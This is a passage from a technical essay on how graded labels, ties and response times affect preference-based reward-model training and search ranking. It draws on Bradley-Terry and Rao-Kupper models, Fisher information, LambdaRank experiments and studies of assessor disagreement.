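loss on new data ≤ training loss + 2R + √(log(1/δ)/n)

Suppose there is one pair and two candidate models, with Δ = 1 and Δ = −1. If the label is a win for A, their losses are 0.31 and 1.31. The best match is 1.31 when the sign is positive and −0.31 when it is negative, so R, the average of the two, is 0.5. A win for B gives the same R. If the label is 0.5, both models have a loss of 0.81, so the best matches are 0.81 and −0.81, and R is 0.

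The general proof turns each graded label into a binary one at random. A label of 0.75, for instance, becomes 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The maximum inside R is a convex function of the labels, so by Jensen's inequality this added randomness can raise its average but never lower it. R is therefore at least as high for binary labels as for graded ones. The proof also covers DPO.

The theorem compares two upper bounds. A lower bound on the error doesn't guarantee a lower error, and the theorem gives no size for the difference. It also doesn't rank five levels above three. Raters who have five levels but only ever use the two ends satisfy the assumption, and their labels are ordinary binary labels, noisier than the three-level labels above. (In their experiments, Liu, Pan and colleagues simulated raters who use only the levels nearest to the true share, which makes finer scales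 less noisy by construction.)

If raters use the scale with bias, the first step fails, because the average label no longer equals the share who prefer A. In the earlier typo example, 95% of raters prefer the clean response, but every rater calls the difference slight, so the labels are 0.75 or 0.25. As an estimate of the 95%, one graded label has an average squared error of 0.0625, compared with 0.0475 for one binary label. Collecting more graded labels doesn't remove the bias.

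Graded labels do better on a close pair. If 60% prefer A and everyone again calls the difference slight, the graded labels average 0.55. This average is also biased, but a single graded label has an expected squared error of 0.0625, compared with 0.24 for a binary label. The average of the binary labels becomes as accurate only at 72 labels per pair. Graded labels can therefore help on close pairs even when raters misuse the scale, although a reward model pools labels across many similar pairs and so can reach 72 with fewer labels on each pair.

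The same reasoning applies to an AI rater that gives probabilities. If it gives one response a 0.8 probability of being better, training on 0.8 directly is less noisy than training on a binary label sampled with that probability. Either way, the reward model inherits any systematic error in the probabilities.

### What coin flips on ties do to the reward difference

Liu, Ge and Zhu derive their formula for the error in the learned Δ from the assumption, described above, that raters choose at random on ties. Under forced choice, A then wins a share P(A wins) + ½ P(tie) of the labels. With unlimited labels, a Bradley-Terry model learns the difference Δ̂ for which σ(Δ̂) equals that share. B gets the other half of the ties, so subtracting B's share from A's removes them:

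σ(Δ̂) − σ(−Δ̂) = P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Putting in the Rao-Kupper probabilities and solving for Δ̂ gives

Δ̂ = Δ + log[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ)) ]

The logarithm always has the opposite sign to Δ, so the learned difference is too small. With θ = 5 and a true difference of 2, raters with a tie option would pick A 59.6% of the time, pick B 2.6% of the time and call a tie 37.7% of the time. If they must choose and they settle ties by coin flip, A wins 78.5% of the labels, which corresponds to a Δ̂ of about 1.30. At the same θ, true differences of 1 and 3 become about 0.58 and 2.15.

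How much the shrinkage matters depends on what the reward model is for. Δ̂ rises whenever Δ rises, so the better response in each pair still gets the higher score. A benchmark that only checks which response scores higher would therefore not detect the shrinkage. But a policy depends on the size of Δ, and as noted above, no single β can correct the shrinkage when θ is 5. The shrinkage also changes trade-offs between prompts. An improvement of 2 on one prompt should count as much as improvements of 1 on each of two prompts, but the learned values are 1.30 for the single improvement and 1.17 for the two smaller ones combined.

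The shrinkage causes a further problem when a prompt has more than two responses, because it is not additive. Suppose A is 1 better than B, and B is 1 better than C. The labels imply a difference of 0.58 for each of those pairs, which adds up to 1.17 (before rounding), but they imply 1.30 for A against C, so no single reward function fits all three pairs. If raters compare the pairs equally often, training produces differences of 0.62, 0.62 and 1.24. The predicted win rates are then within one percentage point of the real ones, so the inconsistency does little harm here.

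Shrinking the reward gaps can do more harm to the ranking of responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose four responses P, Q, R and S have true rewards of 0, 1.5, 2.9 and 3.0, and raters compare P with Q, Q with S, and P with R. The learned rewards are 0 for P, 0.92 for Q, 1.84 for S and 2.06 for R. The model wrongly ranks R above S because the two gaps of 1.5 that link P to S shrink more in total than the single gap of 2.9 between P and R. Reward models score new responses by generalizing from such indirect evidence, so the order can only be relied on for pairs in the data.

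These results assume that raters who are forced to choose settle ties by coin flip. In the Rao-Kupper model, a rater who calls a tie still perceives a small difference in one direction. If forced choice makes the rater follow that leaning, A wins with probability exactly σ(Δ) and there is no bias. If the rater settles every tie by picking the longer response, the error is worse than the shrinkage caused by coin flips. With θ = 5, the longer of two equally good responses wins five times out of six, which gives it a lead of 1.61. Coin-flipping raters give a lead of only 1.30 to a response that is truly better by 2.

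### How much information a label carries

Neither theorem gives a number for what a richer label is worth. Fisher information does. It measures how sharply the probabilities of the possible labels change as Δ changes. If label k has probability p_k, the information in one label is

I(Δ) = Σ (dp_k/dΔ)² / p_k

With n independent labels and a correct model of the rater, the standard error of the best estimate of Δ is about 1/√(nI). If one kind of label has twice the information of another, half as many give the same precision. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* proves a version of this for large tournaments, where the variance of each competitor's fitted strength approaches 1 divided by the total information in that competitor's comparisons. The result covers Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper and several finer scales.

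The figures below are a new calculation with this formula and don't come from that paper. They assume that the rater perceives Δ plus logistic noise and that the thresholds between grades are known. The sum then simplifies to

I = (1 − Σ p_k³) / 3

When two responses are equally good (Δ = 0), a binary label has two outcomes with probability 0.5 each, so its information is (1 − 0.25)/3 = 0.25. With unlimited grades, each outcome has a probability near zero, and the information is 1/3 whatever Δ is. Even an exact report of what the rater perceived therefore gives only a third more information than a binary label at Δ = 0, because the noise in the rater's perception remains. At Δ = 3, A wins 95% of the binary labels, so the outcome is rarely a surprise and the information falls to 0.045, less than a seventh of what unlimited grades would give.

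| Label | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, rater follows a leaning | 0.250 | 0.197 | 0.045 |
| Forced choice, coin flip on ties, θ = 5 | 0.077 | 0.093 | 0.077 |
| Tie option, θ = 5 | 0.231 | 0.254 | 0.160 |
| Tie option, θ = 2 | 0.296 | 0.262 | 0.083 |
| Seven levels, thresholds at ±0.69, ±2 and ±3 | 0.314 | 0.315 | 0.286 |
| Unlimited grades | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

With θ = 5, raters call two equally good responses a tie two thirds of the time. A label with the tie option then gives 0.231. A forced choice gives 0.250 if raters follow their leaning on pairs they would have called ties, and 0.077 if they flip a coin on those pairs. The value of the tie option therefore depends on what raters do without it. Real raters probably fall between the two cases. The HelpSteer2 raters often agreed on a winner between responses with equal helpfulness grades, so at least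 some of their choices on those pairs weren't coin flips.

The tie option is more useful when raters call ties less readily. At Δ = 0 it is most useful at θ = 2, where raters call equal responses a tie a third of the time. It beats even an informative forced choice as long as they do so less than about 62% of the time.

When Δ is away from zero, ties help to separate "better" from "much better", and dropping them discards that information. At Δ = 3 and θ = 5, raters still call a tie 19% of the time, and that percentage changes quickly with Δ, while under an informative forced choice they almost always pick A. Coin flips also provide more information about Δ than informative choices do at Δ = 3, because B then wins 10% of the labels instead of 5%, and that percentage is more sensitive to Δ. Only a loss that accounts for the coin flips can use this information, since plain Bradley-Terry would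 fit a smaller Δ to the extra wins for B.

Most pairs in real data are probably closer than Δ = 3. Liu, Ge and Zhu report that 83.6% of HH-RLHF pairs had an average reward difference between −0.6 and 2.94 across the ten reward models mentioned earlier. At Δ = 1, one label on the seven-level scale is worth 1.6 binary labels, compared with 6.3 at Δ = 3. That still reduces the number of labels needed, which is useful if grading takes little extra time.

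A reward model estimates shared parameters from many pairs, rather than a separate Δ for each. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), a paper on choosing which pairs to send to raters, treats the reward as a weighted sum of response features. Each pair then adds information about the weights in proportion to I(Δ), and the paper picks pairs that make the determinant of the total information matrix large. With binary labels, lopsided pairs add almost nothing unless their features differ greatly. Seven-level labels make lopsided pairs nearly as informative as close ones, so developers who collect grades have less need to search for close pairs.

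Assuming that the thresholds are known overstates the benefit of finer scales, which have more thresholds to estimate. Iannario, Monti and Scalera (2021) account for this in *The number of response categories in ordered response models*. They calculate how precisely ordered logit and similar models estimate the effect of a known feature on a rating. In their simplest example with logistic noise and evenly spaced thresholds, the variance of the estimate is 8.00 with three levels, 5.82 with five, 5.24 with seven and 4.71 with twenty. They conclude that increasing the number of levels up to seven usually improves precision considerably, but going beyond ten adds little. The calculation applies to ratings in general and assumes that raters can use twenty levels as consistently as three.

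### Response times as a measure of strength

Binary labels provide the least information about pairs with the largest differences Δ, where the information falls roughly as e^(−Δ). Similarly, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that, for linear reward functions, the error from binary choices grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. The growth is only polynomial if the learner also knows how long each choice took.

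Psychologists developed the drift-diffusion model to explain quick decisions. In this model, evidence starts at zero and drifts at a rate Δ, the strength of the preference, with random noise added. The rater picks A when the evidence reaches an upper barrier and B when it reaches a lower one. If the barriers are at ½ and −½, the choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly, and the average decision time is tanh(Δ/2)/(2Δ). When Δ goes from 3 to 6, A's share of choices rises only from 95.3% to 99.8%, but the average time falls by 45%. If A is coded as +1 and B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time is exactly 2Δ, so this ratio measures preference strength even when raters always agree.

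*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same ratio for a model that must adapt to a new kind of person from a few labeled examples in its prompt. According to the paper's proof, binary labels alone don't allow this adaptation for every possible set of human preferences, and adding response times removes this limitation.

Measured times include the time a rater spends reading the two responses, which for long texts could be far longer than the time spent choosing. Sawarni and colleagues treat this extra time as known in their main analysis and note that in language tasks it may depend on the text. They design their loss so that small errors in the assumed time have little effect, and they test it on images, which people take in much faster than text.

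*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relies on weaker assumptions. It uses only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons, such as those from one rater. The reward model learns to give a larger Δ to a rater's quick choices than to the same rater's slow ones. In simulations where raters differed in speed, the method matched Bradley-Terry with 61–83% of the data. The same caution makes sense for grades, because one rater's "much better" may be another's "better", though a single rater's grades can still be in the right order.

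### When choices don't reveal importance

The calculations so far treat Δ as something a developer can learn from binary labels, but slowly. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that a developer may never be able to learn what they need from binary labels. They prove that no training method using only binary labels can pick the best available model in every case.

The proof uses two models and two prompts. The first model gives the better response to one prompt, and the second model gives the better response to the other. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they want different models. Because their binary labels are identical, any method will return the same model to both, and one developer will get the wrong model.

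Such conflicts arise only if improving one response makes another worse. A policy that could pick the best response to each prompt separately would need only the order of the responses. In practice, prompts share the same parameters, so training on one can worsen the response to another. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the loss on 27% of them ended higher than it began.

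The proof also assumes that the labels contain no noise. Under Bradley-Terry, voters would agree more often on the more important difference, so the two developers' labels would differ. Whitfill and Slocum reply that fixing a spelling error and fixing dangerous medical advice both win nearly every vote, so Bradley-Terry gives them about the same Δ. This is their best argument, and collecting more binary labels wouldn't solve this problem.

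Their other two arguments are weaker. One is that most datasets have only one label per pair, which can't show how often one response would beat the other, but a reward model can learn win rates from similar pairs. They also collected strength ratings for more than 25,000 pairs and found that the ratings don't follow a logistic distribution. But Bradley-Terry only requires the noise on a single pair to be logistic, and ratings pooled across thousands of different pairs are weak evidence about that noise.

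Their remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. The reward model then fits Δ to the stated amount by minimizing the squared error. They prove that this finds the best model once the data cover every prompt and pair of responses. The proof assumes that the amounts equal the true differences in value and reflect the developer's values. If raters cared less than the developer about medical errors, the method would find the wrong model. The payments were also hypothetical. Naming an amount seems to add little work, since raters reported that it added roughly 6–10% to the time per comparison.

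Ordinary grades record some of what binary labels miss about how much better one response is than another. Suppose one model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt and another fixes a spelling error on each of two other prompts. Binary labels favor the second model by two wins to one. If "significantly better" counts as 3 and "slightly better" as 1, the first model leads by 3 to 2. But it would lose by 3 to 4 if the second model fixed spelling errors on four prompts, because the scale can't record that the medical error matters a hundred times as much. Learned thresholds wouldn't necessarily fix this, since ordered logit estimates the distance between grades from how inconsistently raters use them.

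Whitfill and Slocum also tested how often the difference affects the choice of model. They built pairs of simple models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could say which whole model they preferred. DPO favored a model the rater liked at least as much as the other in 83.3% of 401 cases, and a version of DPO trained on the payments did so in 90.3%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, DPO was right a third of the time and the payment version 92% of the time.

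## Experiments in search ranking with graded labels and tied documents

Search data is well suited to testing richer labels because assessors grade each document separately. Researchers can turn the same grades into binary labels, graded labels or ties, and train the same ranker on each. For any two documents returned for a query, the one with the higher grade is preferred, and equal grades count as a tie. A list of 50 graded documents therefore yields 1,225 pairs with no further work from the assessors.

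### RankNet's tie target

Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, introduced RankNet with a target probability for each pair. The target is 1 if the first document should rank higher, 0 if the second should, and 0.5 if they should rank equally. With Δ as the first document's score minus the second's, the gradient of the loss is

σ(Δ) − target

A tied pair gets the soft label of 0.5 described earlier, which pulls the two scores together. Each pair moves its two documents by equal amounts in opposite directions. Burges compares these movements to forces, and the total force on a document is the sum over all its pairs.

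Burges and colleagues tested the tie target on artificial data. They gave each document 50 random features, computed its relevance with a random cubic polynomial, and sorted the results into six grades. Then they trained a small neural network with and without the tied pairs, which added about a fifth to the number of pairs:

| Training documents | Test pairs in the right order, no ties | With ties |
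|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.5% | 59.6% |
| 500 | 67.0% | 66.9% |
| 1,000 | 68.1% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 | 69.0% | 68.8% |

They concluded that training on ties makes little difference, at least for this kind of data. One likely reason is that the grades came from a formula and contained no rating errors, so the other pairs already gave reliable information about the order. The test also measured only order, so this table would not show whether the ties made the gaps between scores more accurate.

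### How LambdaRank uses grades

RankNet uses grades only to decide which document in a pair should rank higher. A pair with grades 4 and 3 has the same target as a pair with grades 4 and 0, and a mistake at the bottom of the list counts as much as one at the top. NDCG accounts for both grade differences and position, but gradient descent can't optimize it directly. A small change in the scores usually doesn't change the order, so NDCG stays constant until two documents swap places, then jumps.

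Burges, Ragno and Le, in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, avoided this problem by writing down the gradient they wanted instead of deriving it from a loss. Their method, LambdaRank, sorts the documents by their current scores, takes RankNet's gradient for each pair, and multiplies it by the change in NDCG that would result from swapping the two documents:

gradient size = σ(−Δ) × |difference in gain| × |difference in 1/log₂(1 + position)| / best possible DCG

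Here Δ is the better document's score minus the worse one's. The team tried ten formulas of this kind and kept the one that worked best on web search data.

Suppose a ranker returns documents A, B, C and D in that order, with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their grades are 1, 3, 1 and 0, so B should be first. The NDCG is 0.73.

| Pair | Grades | RankNet gradient size | NDCG change from a swap | LambdaRank gradient size |
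|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 3 | 0.731 | 0.272 | 0.199 |
| A and C | 1, 1 | 0.381 with a tie target | 0 | 0 |
| A and D | 1, 0 | 0.047 | 0.070 | 0.003 |
| B and C | 3, 1 | 0.269 | 0.097 | 0.026 |
| B and D | 3, 0 | 0.119 | 0.172 | 0.021 |
| C and D | 1, 0 | 0.269 | 0.009 | 0.002 |

RankNet has the same gradient for B and C as for C and D, because both pairs are in the right order with scores one point apart. LambdaRank's gradient is about eleven times as large for B and C as for C and D. A factor of 6 comes from the grades, since the gains differ by 6 instead of 1, and a factor of 1.9 comes from the higher positions.

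Swapping A and C leaves NDCG unchanged, so LambdaRank has no gradient for that pair, whether their scores differ by 2 or by 200. Other pairs still change their scores. In this list, the pairs with B lower A's score more than C's, which happens to bring the two scores closer together, but LambdaRank doesn't require documents with equal labels to end up with equal scores.

Merging grades creates more of these ignored pairs. If every grade above 0 counts as relevant, A, B and C are tied and the list is already perfect. The largest gradient in the table, which would have lifted B above A, disappears, and the remaining ones only push D further down. A tie target of 0.5 wouldn't correct the mistake either, because it would pull A and B toward the same score without putting B ahead.

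A large share of the document pairs in a search dataset can be ties. *Learning to Rank when Grades Matter* (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2023) lists how common each grade is in three public datasets. If every query had the same mix of grades, about 28% of pairs would be ties in the Yahoo dataset, 39% in Web30K and 93% in Istella. Almost all of the ties in Istella would be between two irrelevant documents.

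LambdaRank seems to optimize NDCG well on its training data even though it ignores ties between documents. In *On Using Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation for IR Measures*, Yue and Burges took trained LambdaRank networks and varied one weight at a time. Average NDCG on the training queries peaked very close to the weights that LambdaRank had found, so the networks were near a local optimum of NDCG, although LambdaRank's gradient was only a heuristic.

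LambdaRank also beat RankNet on web search data with 10,000 training queries. At the longer cutoffs, a linear LambdaRank model did as well as a two-layer RankNet. On a company's internal search data, with only 400 queries in total, LambdaRank had better averages, but the error bars overlapped. These comparisons don't isolate the value of grades, because LambdaRank adds weights for position as well as for grade.

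The method is still widely used as LambdaMART, which applies the same gradients to decision trees. Each new tree predicts the gradients left by the trees before it, and the model adds up the trees' outputs. LambdaMART is the default ranking method in XGBoost, a popular machine learning library. XGBoost's guide, *Learning to Rank*, says that the software skips pairs with the same label and that the benefit of weighting pairs by a ranking measure is still debated.

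### Adding ties to the training data

A ranker can reach an optimum on its training queries and still do badly on new ones. Training on ties might help it generalize. If a long page and a short page have the same grade, the tie is evidence that length matters little for that query. Without the tie, the model has to learn this from pairs in which one document is better, and in those pairs length may happen to correlate with quality.

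In *Learning to rank with ties* (2008), Zhou and colleagues trained rankers on preferences and ties together, using gradient boosting and statistical models of paired comparisons, the family that includes Bradley-Terry and its Rao-Kupper extension. They tested the new methods on three public datasets and found them effective.

Ties should also help more when the tied documents really are equal. Merging two grades turns some real differences into ties, which removes those pairs from the preferences and trains the model to give equal scores to documents that assessors had distinguished. For language models, this suggests that a tie option is more useful when raters can also record slight preferences, because fewer unequal pairs end up as ties.

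Zhou and colleagues found that including ties helped, whereas ties made little difference in the earlier RankNet test. The two studies used different data, rankers and ways of including ties, and any of these could explain the different results. Together they are weak evidence that including ties improves the order of search results, and they don't establish how large the improvement is.

### Training the same ranker on binary and graded labels

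The case for graded labels is stronger in search ranking, though many comparisons change something besides the labels. In *BiXSE*, Tsirigotis, Adlakha and colleagues (2025) ran one of the more direct tests. They worked on dense retrieval, in which a model turns queries and documents into vectors and ranks documents by how closely their vectors match the query's.

Dense retrievers usually learn from binary labels. The standard loss, InfoNCE, trains the model to pick out the one relevant document for each query from a batch in which every other document counts as irrelevant. BiXSE replaces the binary label with a grade. A large language model rates how well a document answers a query from 1 to 5, and the method averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. After rescaling to a number z between 0 and 1, the loss for a document with score s is

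loss = −z log σ(s) − (1 − z) log σ(−s)

This loss has the same form as the soft-label loss for preferences, but s is the score of a single document instead of the difference between two scores. A document with z = 0.7 has its optimum at s = 0.85. Two documents with the same grade have the same optimum, so the loss pulls their scores together without comparing them. Training on item grades therefore handles ties, unlike LambdaRank.

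BiXSE outperformed InfoNCE with all five models in the main comparison. On TREC-DL, a test set with human relevance grades, it improved NDCG@10, which counts only the first ten results, by 12.6% for the smallest model and by 0.8% to 3.7% for the other four. These gains combine the effects of the grades and the new loss. Another experiment isolated the effect of the grades by keeping BiXSE's loss and rounding the grades to 0 or 1. Performance fell consistently, so at least some of the benefit came from the grades. Tsirigotis and colleagues ran this experiment on only one small model, with half a billion parameters.

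Another experiment varied the minimum grade a document needed to stay in the training data, while keeping the number of examples fixed. InfoNCE, which uses binary labels, kept improving as the minimum rose to 0.9. Binary training counts a partly relevant document as fully relevant, so removing such documents removes misleading labels. BiXSE, which uses graded labels, did best with a minimum of around 0.7 and got worse above it. Graded training could therefore make use of documents that harmed binary training, although it too benefited from leaving out the least relevant ones.

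Grades also helped when a language model did the ranking itself. A model with 32 billion parameters had an NDCG@10 of 65.1 when it rated documents from 0 to 3 and 62.9 when it chose between irrelevant and relevant. However, the four-level instructions followed the guidelines that the human assessors had used for the test set, which may explain some of the difference.

### Where to draw the line between relevant and irrelevant

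A comparison of binary and graded labels also depends on how the researchers made the binary ones. Wullach, Shapira and Cohen (2026), in *The Overlooked Role of Graded Relevance Thresholds in Multilingual Dense Retrieval*, had GPT-4o grade passages from 0 to 3 and then trained the same retriever on three binary versions of those grades. Passages counted as relevant if their grade was at least 1 in the first version, at least 2 in the second, and 3 in the third. They repeated this in six languages with 50,000 to 300,000 training examples.

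The best threshold depended on the language. Finnish and Arabic, for which the retriever had seen less text, did better with a low threshold, while languages with more text did better with a high one. Wullach and colleagues suggest that the retriever still needed a wide variety of relevant examples in Finnish and Arabic, but already had that variety in the other languages, so weaker examples there mostly added noise. Training with a badly chosen threshold often made the retriever worse than it had been before.

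The best threshold also depends on the rater. Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model, gave the same passages more 2s and fewer 3s than GPT-4o did, so a rule such as "only 3 counts as relevant" selects different passages depending on which model graded them. The pattern across languages mostly held with Gemma's grades, but Spanish now did slightly better with a threshold of 2.

The experiment shows that binary training can do badly because of the threshold alone. A study that compares graded labels with one arbitrary binary version may therefore exaggerate the value of grades. None of these retrievers trained on the grades, so the experiment doesn't show that graded training is better than binary training with the right threshold. Developers face a similar choice of threshold with preference data, since they can count "slightly better" as a win, call it a tie or drop the pair.

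### Choosing the measure to train on

The measure that guides training also determines how much of the label information a ranker uses. Precision at ten, for example, is the share of relevant documents among the first ten results. It needs binary labels, and swapping two documents changes it only if exactly one of them is relevant and exactly one is in the first ten. LambdaRank with this measure therefore has no gradient for most pairs.

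The XGBoost guide calls the pairs that produce a gradient "effective pairs". In the four-document list above, NDCG has five effective pairs with the full grades but only three if every grade above 0 counts as relevant. The guide recommends training on NDCG or plain RankNet when data is scarce, because they use more pairs. With plenty of data, it recommends training on the measure the ranker will be tested on.

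Rankers trained on measures of the whole list have done better on precision at ten than rankers trained on precision at ten itself. In that test, training on average precision, which covers the whole list but uses only binary labels, worked at least as well as training on NDCG. So when the final test is binary, it can help more to train on more of the list than to use more grades.

### Predicting grades as well as order

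When Burges and colleagues introduced RankNet, they argued that a ranker shouldn't try to predict grades. Users see only the order, so learning the boundaries between grades means solving "an unnecessarily hard problem." Their results on 17,004 web queries fit this view. A linear RankNet had an NDCG of 0.477, compared with 0.412 for a linear version of PRank, which learns a score and a set of thresholds between grades. But the two methods also learn in different ways, so the thresholds may not be the reason for PRank's lower score.

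Yan and colleagues made a more controlled comparison nearly two decades later. They trained the same neural network with different losses and measured both the order and the share of documents for which the model predicted the right grade. "Lambda" in the table is a ranking loss that weights pairs by their effect on NDCG, as LambdaRank does. "Classification" treats the five grades as separate categories, and "thresholds" is an ordered logit for single documents. Each cell gives NDCG@10 and then the accuracy of the grades:

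| Training loss | Web30K | Yahoo | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda | 0.506, 57.1% | 0.772, 29.9% | 0.731, 95.8% |
| Classification | 0.503, 60.2% | 0.772, 52.6% | 0.711, 96.1% |
| Thresholds | 0.495, 59.5% | 0.769, 51.6% | 0.715, 96.1% |
| Classification and Lambda | 0.511, 60.3% | 0.773, 52.3% | 0.729, 96.1% |

Lambda was clearly better at ordering documents only on Istella. On Yahoo it tied with classification on order but got far fewer of the grades right. Its 29.9% is worse than always guessing the most common grade, which would be right about 36% of the time. (Lambda doesn't predict grades, so the team fitted thresholds to its scores after training.)

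On each dataset, some combination of grade prediction and Lambda losses had the highest NDCG, although the gain over Lambda alone was only 0.001 to 0.005. Adding grade prediction may help because it lets the model learn from tied documents, or because it provides information about how documents for different queries compare. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

### What carries over to training language models

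RankNet and the usual reward model use the same loss, and the usual accuracy test for a reward model, like the tests in search ranking, checks only the order of the scores. The search experiments should therefore be a reasonable guide to whether graded labels help a reward model pick the better of two responses, but they are a much weaker guide to what happens when a policy trains on the rewards.

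Ranking depends only on the order of the scores, while a policy depends on the size of the gaps between them. Suppose two reward models both score response A above response B, one by 0.1 and the other by 5. They give the same ranking, but with β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.1 under the first model and by 148 under the second. The gap matters just as much when A and B are equally good, so LambdaRank's success does not support dropping ties from preference data.

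The experiment by Yan and colleagues supports part of this argument, since it shows that a model can order documents well while its scores predict their grades poorly. But the low accuracy on Yahoo could have two causes. The score gaps between documents for the same query may be wrong, which would also harm a policy. Or each query may have its own offset, which affects neither a ranking loss nor a policy but makes a single set of thresholds fit badly. It is unclear from the accuracy figures how much each cause contributed.

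LambdaRank's weights are also a poor fit for preference data. This data usually has two responses per prompt, always in first and second position, so only the grades could make one pair count more than another. But NDCG divides by the best possible score for the same list. Swapping two responses graded 4 and 0 changes NDCG by 0.37. The change is also 0.37 for grades of 1 and 0, and it is 0.15 for grades of 4 and 3. A barely useful response that beats a useless one would therefore get as much weight as an excellent one that does. Leaving out the division would fix this and give a loss close to the weighted Bradley-Terry loss that Wang and colleagues used. LambdaRank's approach could be more useful for longer lists of responses, which some developers do use to train language models.

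Another difference is that the ranker in these experiments sorted documents collected beforehand, while a policy writes its own responses. If the ranker scored keyword-stuffed pages too highly, the damage was limited to the few such pages in the lists. The same flaw in a reward model can do much more harm, because training moves the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including kinds of text that were rare or absent in the training data. Real search engines face a milder version of this problem because website owners write pages to rank well, but a fixed test collection doesn't include their reactions.

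Best-of-n sampling is closer to search. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. All that matters is which response ranks first, much as in NDCG@1, which counts only the first result. Results from search should carry over best when n is small, because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusual response that the reward model overrates.

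Ties in search also differ from ties in direct comparisons of responses. Search ties follow from the grades, so they need no extra labeling and are always consistent. If A and B have the same grade, and B and C do too, then A and C must also be tied. A rater who compares responses directly might call A and B a tie, and B and C a tie, but still prefer A to C. But ties derived from grades can hide real preferences, as the HelpSteer2 comparisons showed. Developers who turn equal grades into ties, as in search, would be training the reward model to ignore those preferences.

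## Whether grades and assessor disagreement change which search system wins

The search experiments above treated the assessors' grades as correct, but two assessors often disagree about whether a document is relevant at all. Researchers have asked since the 1960s whether this disagreement affects comparisons of search systems. It usually changes every system's score but has little effect on the order of the systems. Several exceptions involve graded judgments.

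### Voorhees's test

The best-known test is Ellen Voorhees's *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000). Voorhees, who worked at NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, used three sets of binary judgments for 48 topics from the fourth TREC. The person who wrote each topic judged its documents first. Two other assessors then judged a sample of up to 200 relevant and 200 irrelevant documents.

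Overlap is the number of documents that both assessors call relevant, divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. If two assessors each mark 100 documents as relevant and have 60 in common, their overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. The topic authors had an overlap of 0.42 with one group of assessors and 0.49 with the other.

Even these figures are too high for the full set of judged documents. The sample included 91% of the documents that the author had called relevant but only 14% of the others, so it missed many that a second assessor might have called relevant. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) corrects for this and estimates overlaps of 0.295 and 0.350.

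Voorhees then built many complete sets of judgments by choosing one of the three assessors for each topic. Each set produced a ranking of the systems by mean average precision, a binary measure that rewards placing relevant documents early in the list. Kendall's tau (τ) measures how similar two such rankings are:

τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. The share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in opposite order is (1 − τ)/2.

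The mean τ was 0.938, so two rankings disagreed on average on about 3% of pairs, or about 16 of the 528 pairs among the 33 systems that searched the full collection. Two sets drawn this way use the same assessor on about a third of the topics, which probably raises τ a little. In her slides, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees adds that a system's absolute score changes with the assessor, so only comparisons between systems are meaningful.

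### Why the errors mostly cancel

Lesk and Salton found the same pattern in 1968: assessors had only about 30% agreement, but the order of the three search techniques was stable. Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues (2016), in *Assessors Agreement*, recount two of Lesk and Salton's explanations: each comparison averages over many queries, and assessors disagree mainly about borderline documents.

Averaging over more topics makes a change of assessor less likely to change which system wins. Suppose system A's true average precision is 0.03 higher than system B's, and changing the assessor shifts the difference on a single topic by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.10. On one topic, B would score higher 38% of the time. Averaging over nine topics would reduce that to 18%. Averaging over 48 topics would reduce the standard deviation to 0.10/√48 = 0.014, and B would score higher only 2%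 of the time.

System rankings are less stable in small tests. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) reports a test of search across languages in which second assessors judged 28 combinations of topic and language. When systems were ranked by NDCG for the first 20 results, Kendall's τ between the original and second assessors' rankings was 0.829 for Chinese and 0.650 for another language. A τ of 0.650 means that 17.5% of system pairs changed order.

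Averaging over topics works only if the errors are independent of the systems. If an assessor's habits favor B by 0.04 on every topic, B wins however many topics there are. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* gives some evidence for this. In its simulations, the order of the systems was less stable when the chance of a changed judgment depended on how highly the systems had ranked a document than when the chance was the same for every document.

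The direction of the errors matters too. The same paper recounts simulations by Carterette and Soboroff in which conservative assessors left the order of systems stable, but liberal ones, who accept too many documents as relevant, disrupted it. Liberal errors probably do more damage because irrelevant documents are so common. The TREC-4 authors called only about 8% of the judged documents relevant. An assessor who wrongly accepts 5% of the irrelevant documents would add false positives equal to more than half the number of relevant documents.

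### What a high tau can hide

Researchers still treat two sets of judgments as interchangeable if the system rankings they produce correlate with a τ of at least 0.9. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) applies this standard to AI judgments and reports a τ of 0.90 to 0.93 between their system rankings and those from the reference judgments. Most disagreements about individual documents were between neighboring grades.

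But τ also depends on which systems are compared. Very weak systems finish last whoever judges them, so every pair that includes one adds to the agreement. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) reexamined a test in which human and AI judgments ranked 75 systems with a τ of 0.89. Without the 15 weakest systems, τ fell to 0.84. By the formula above, the two rankings disagreed on about 150 of the original 2,775 pairs, and about 140 of those pairs were among the top 60 systems.

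A swap between first and second place also affects τ no more than a swap between 59th and 60th, but a developer who wants to pick the best system cares mostly about the top of the ranking. One system in the same test scored 0.81 with AI judgments and 0.63 with human ones, a difference that barely affects τ.

### Binary and graded relevance

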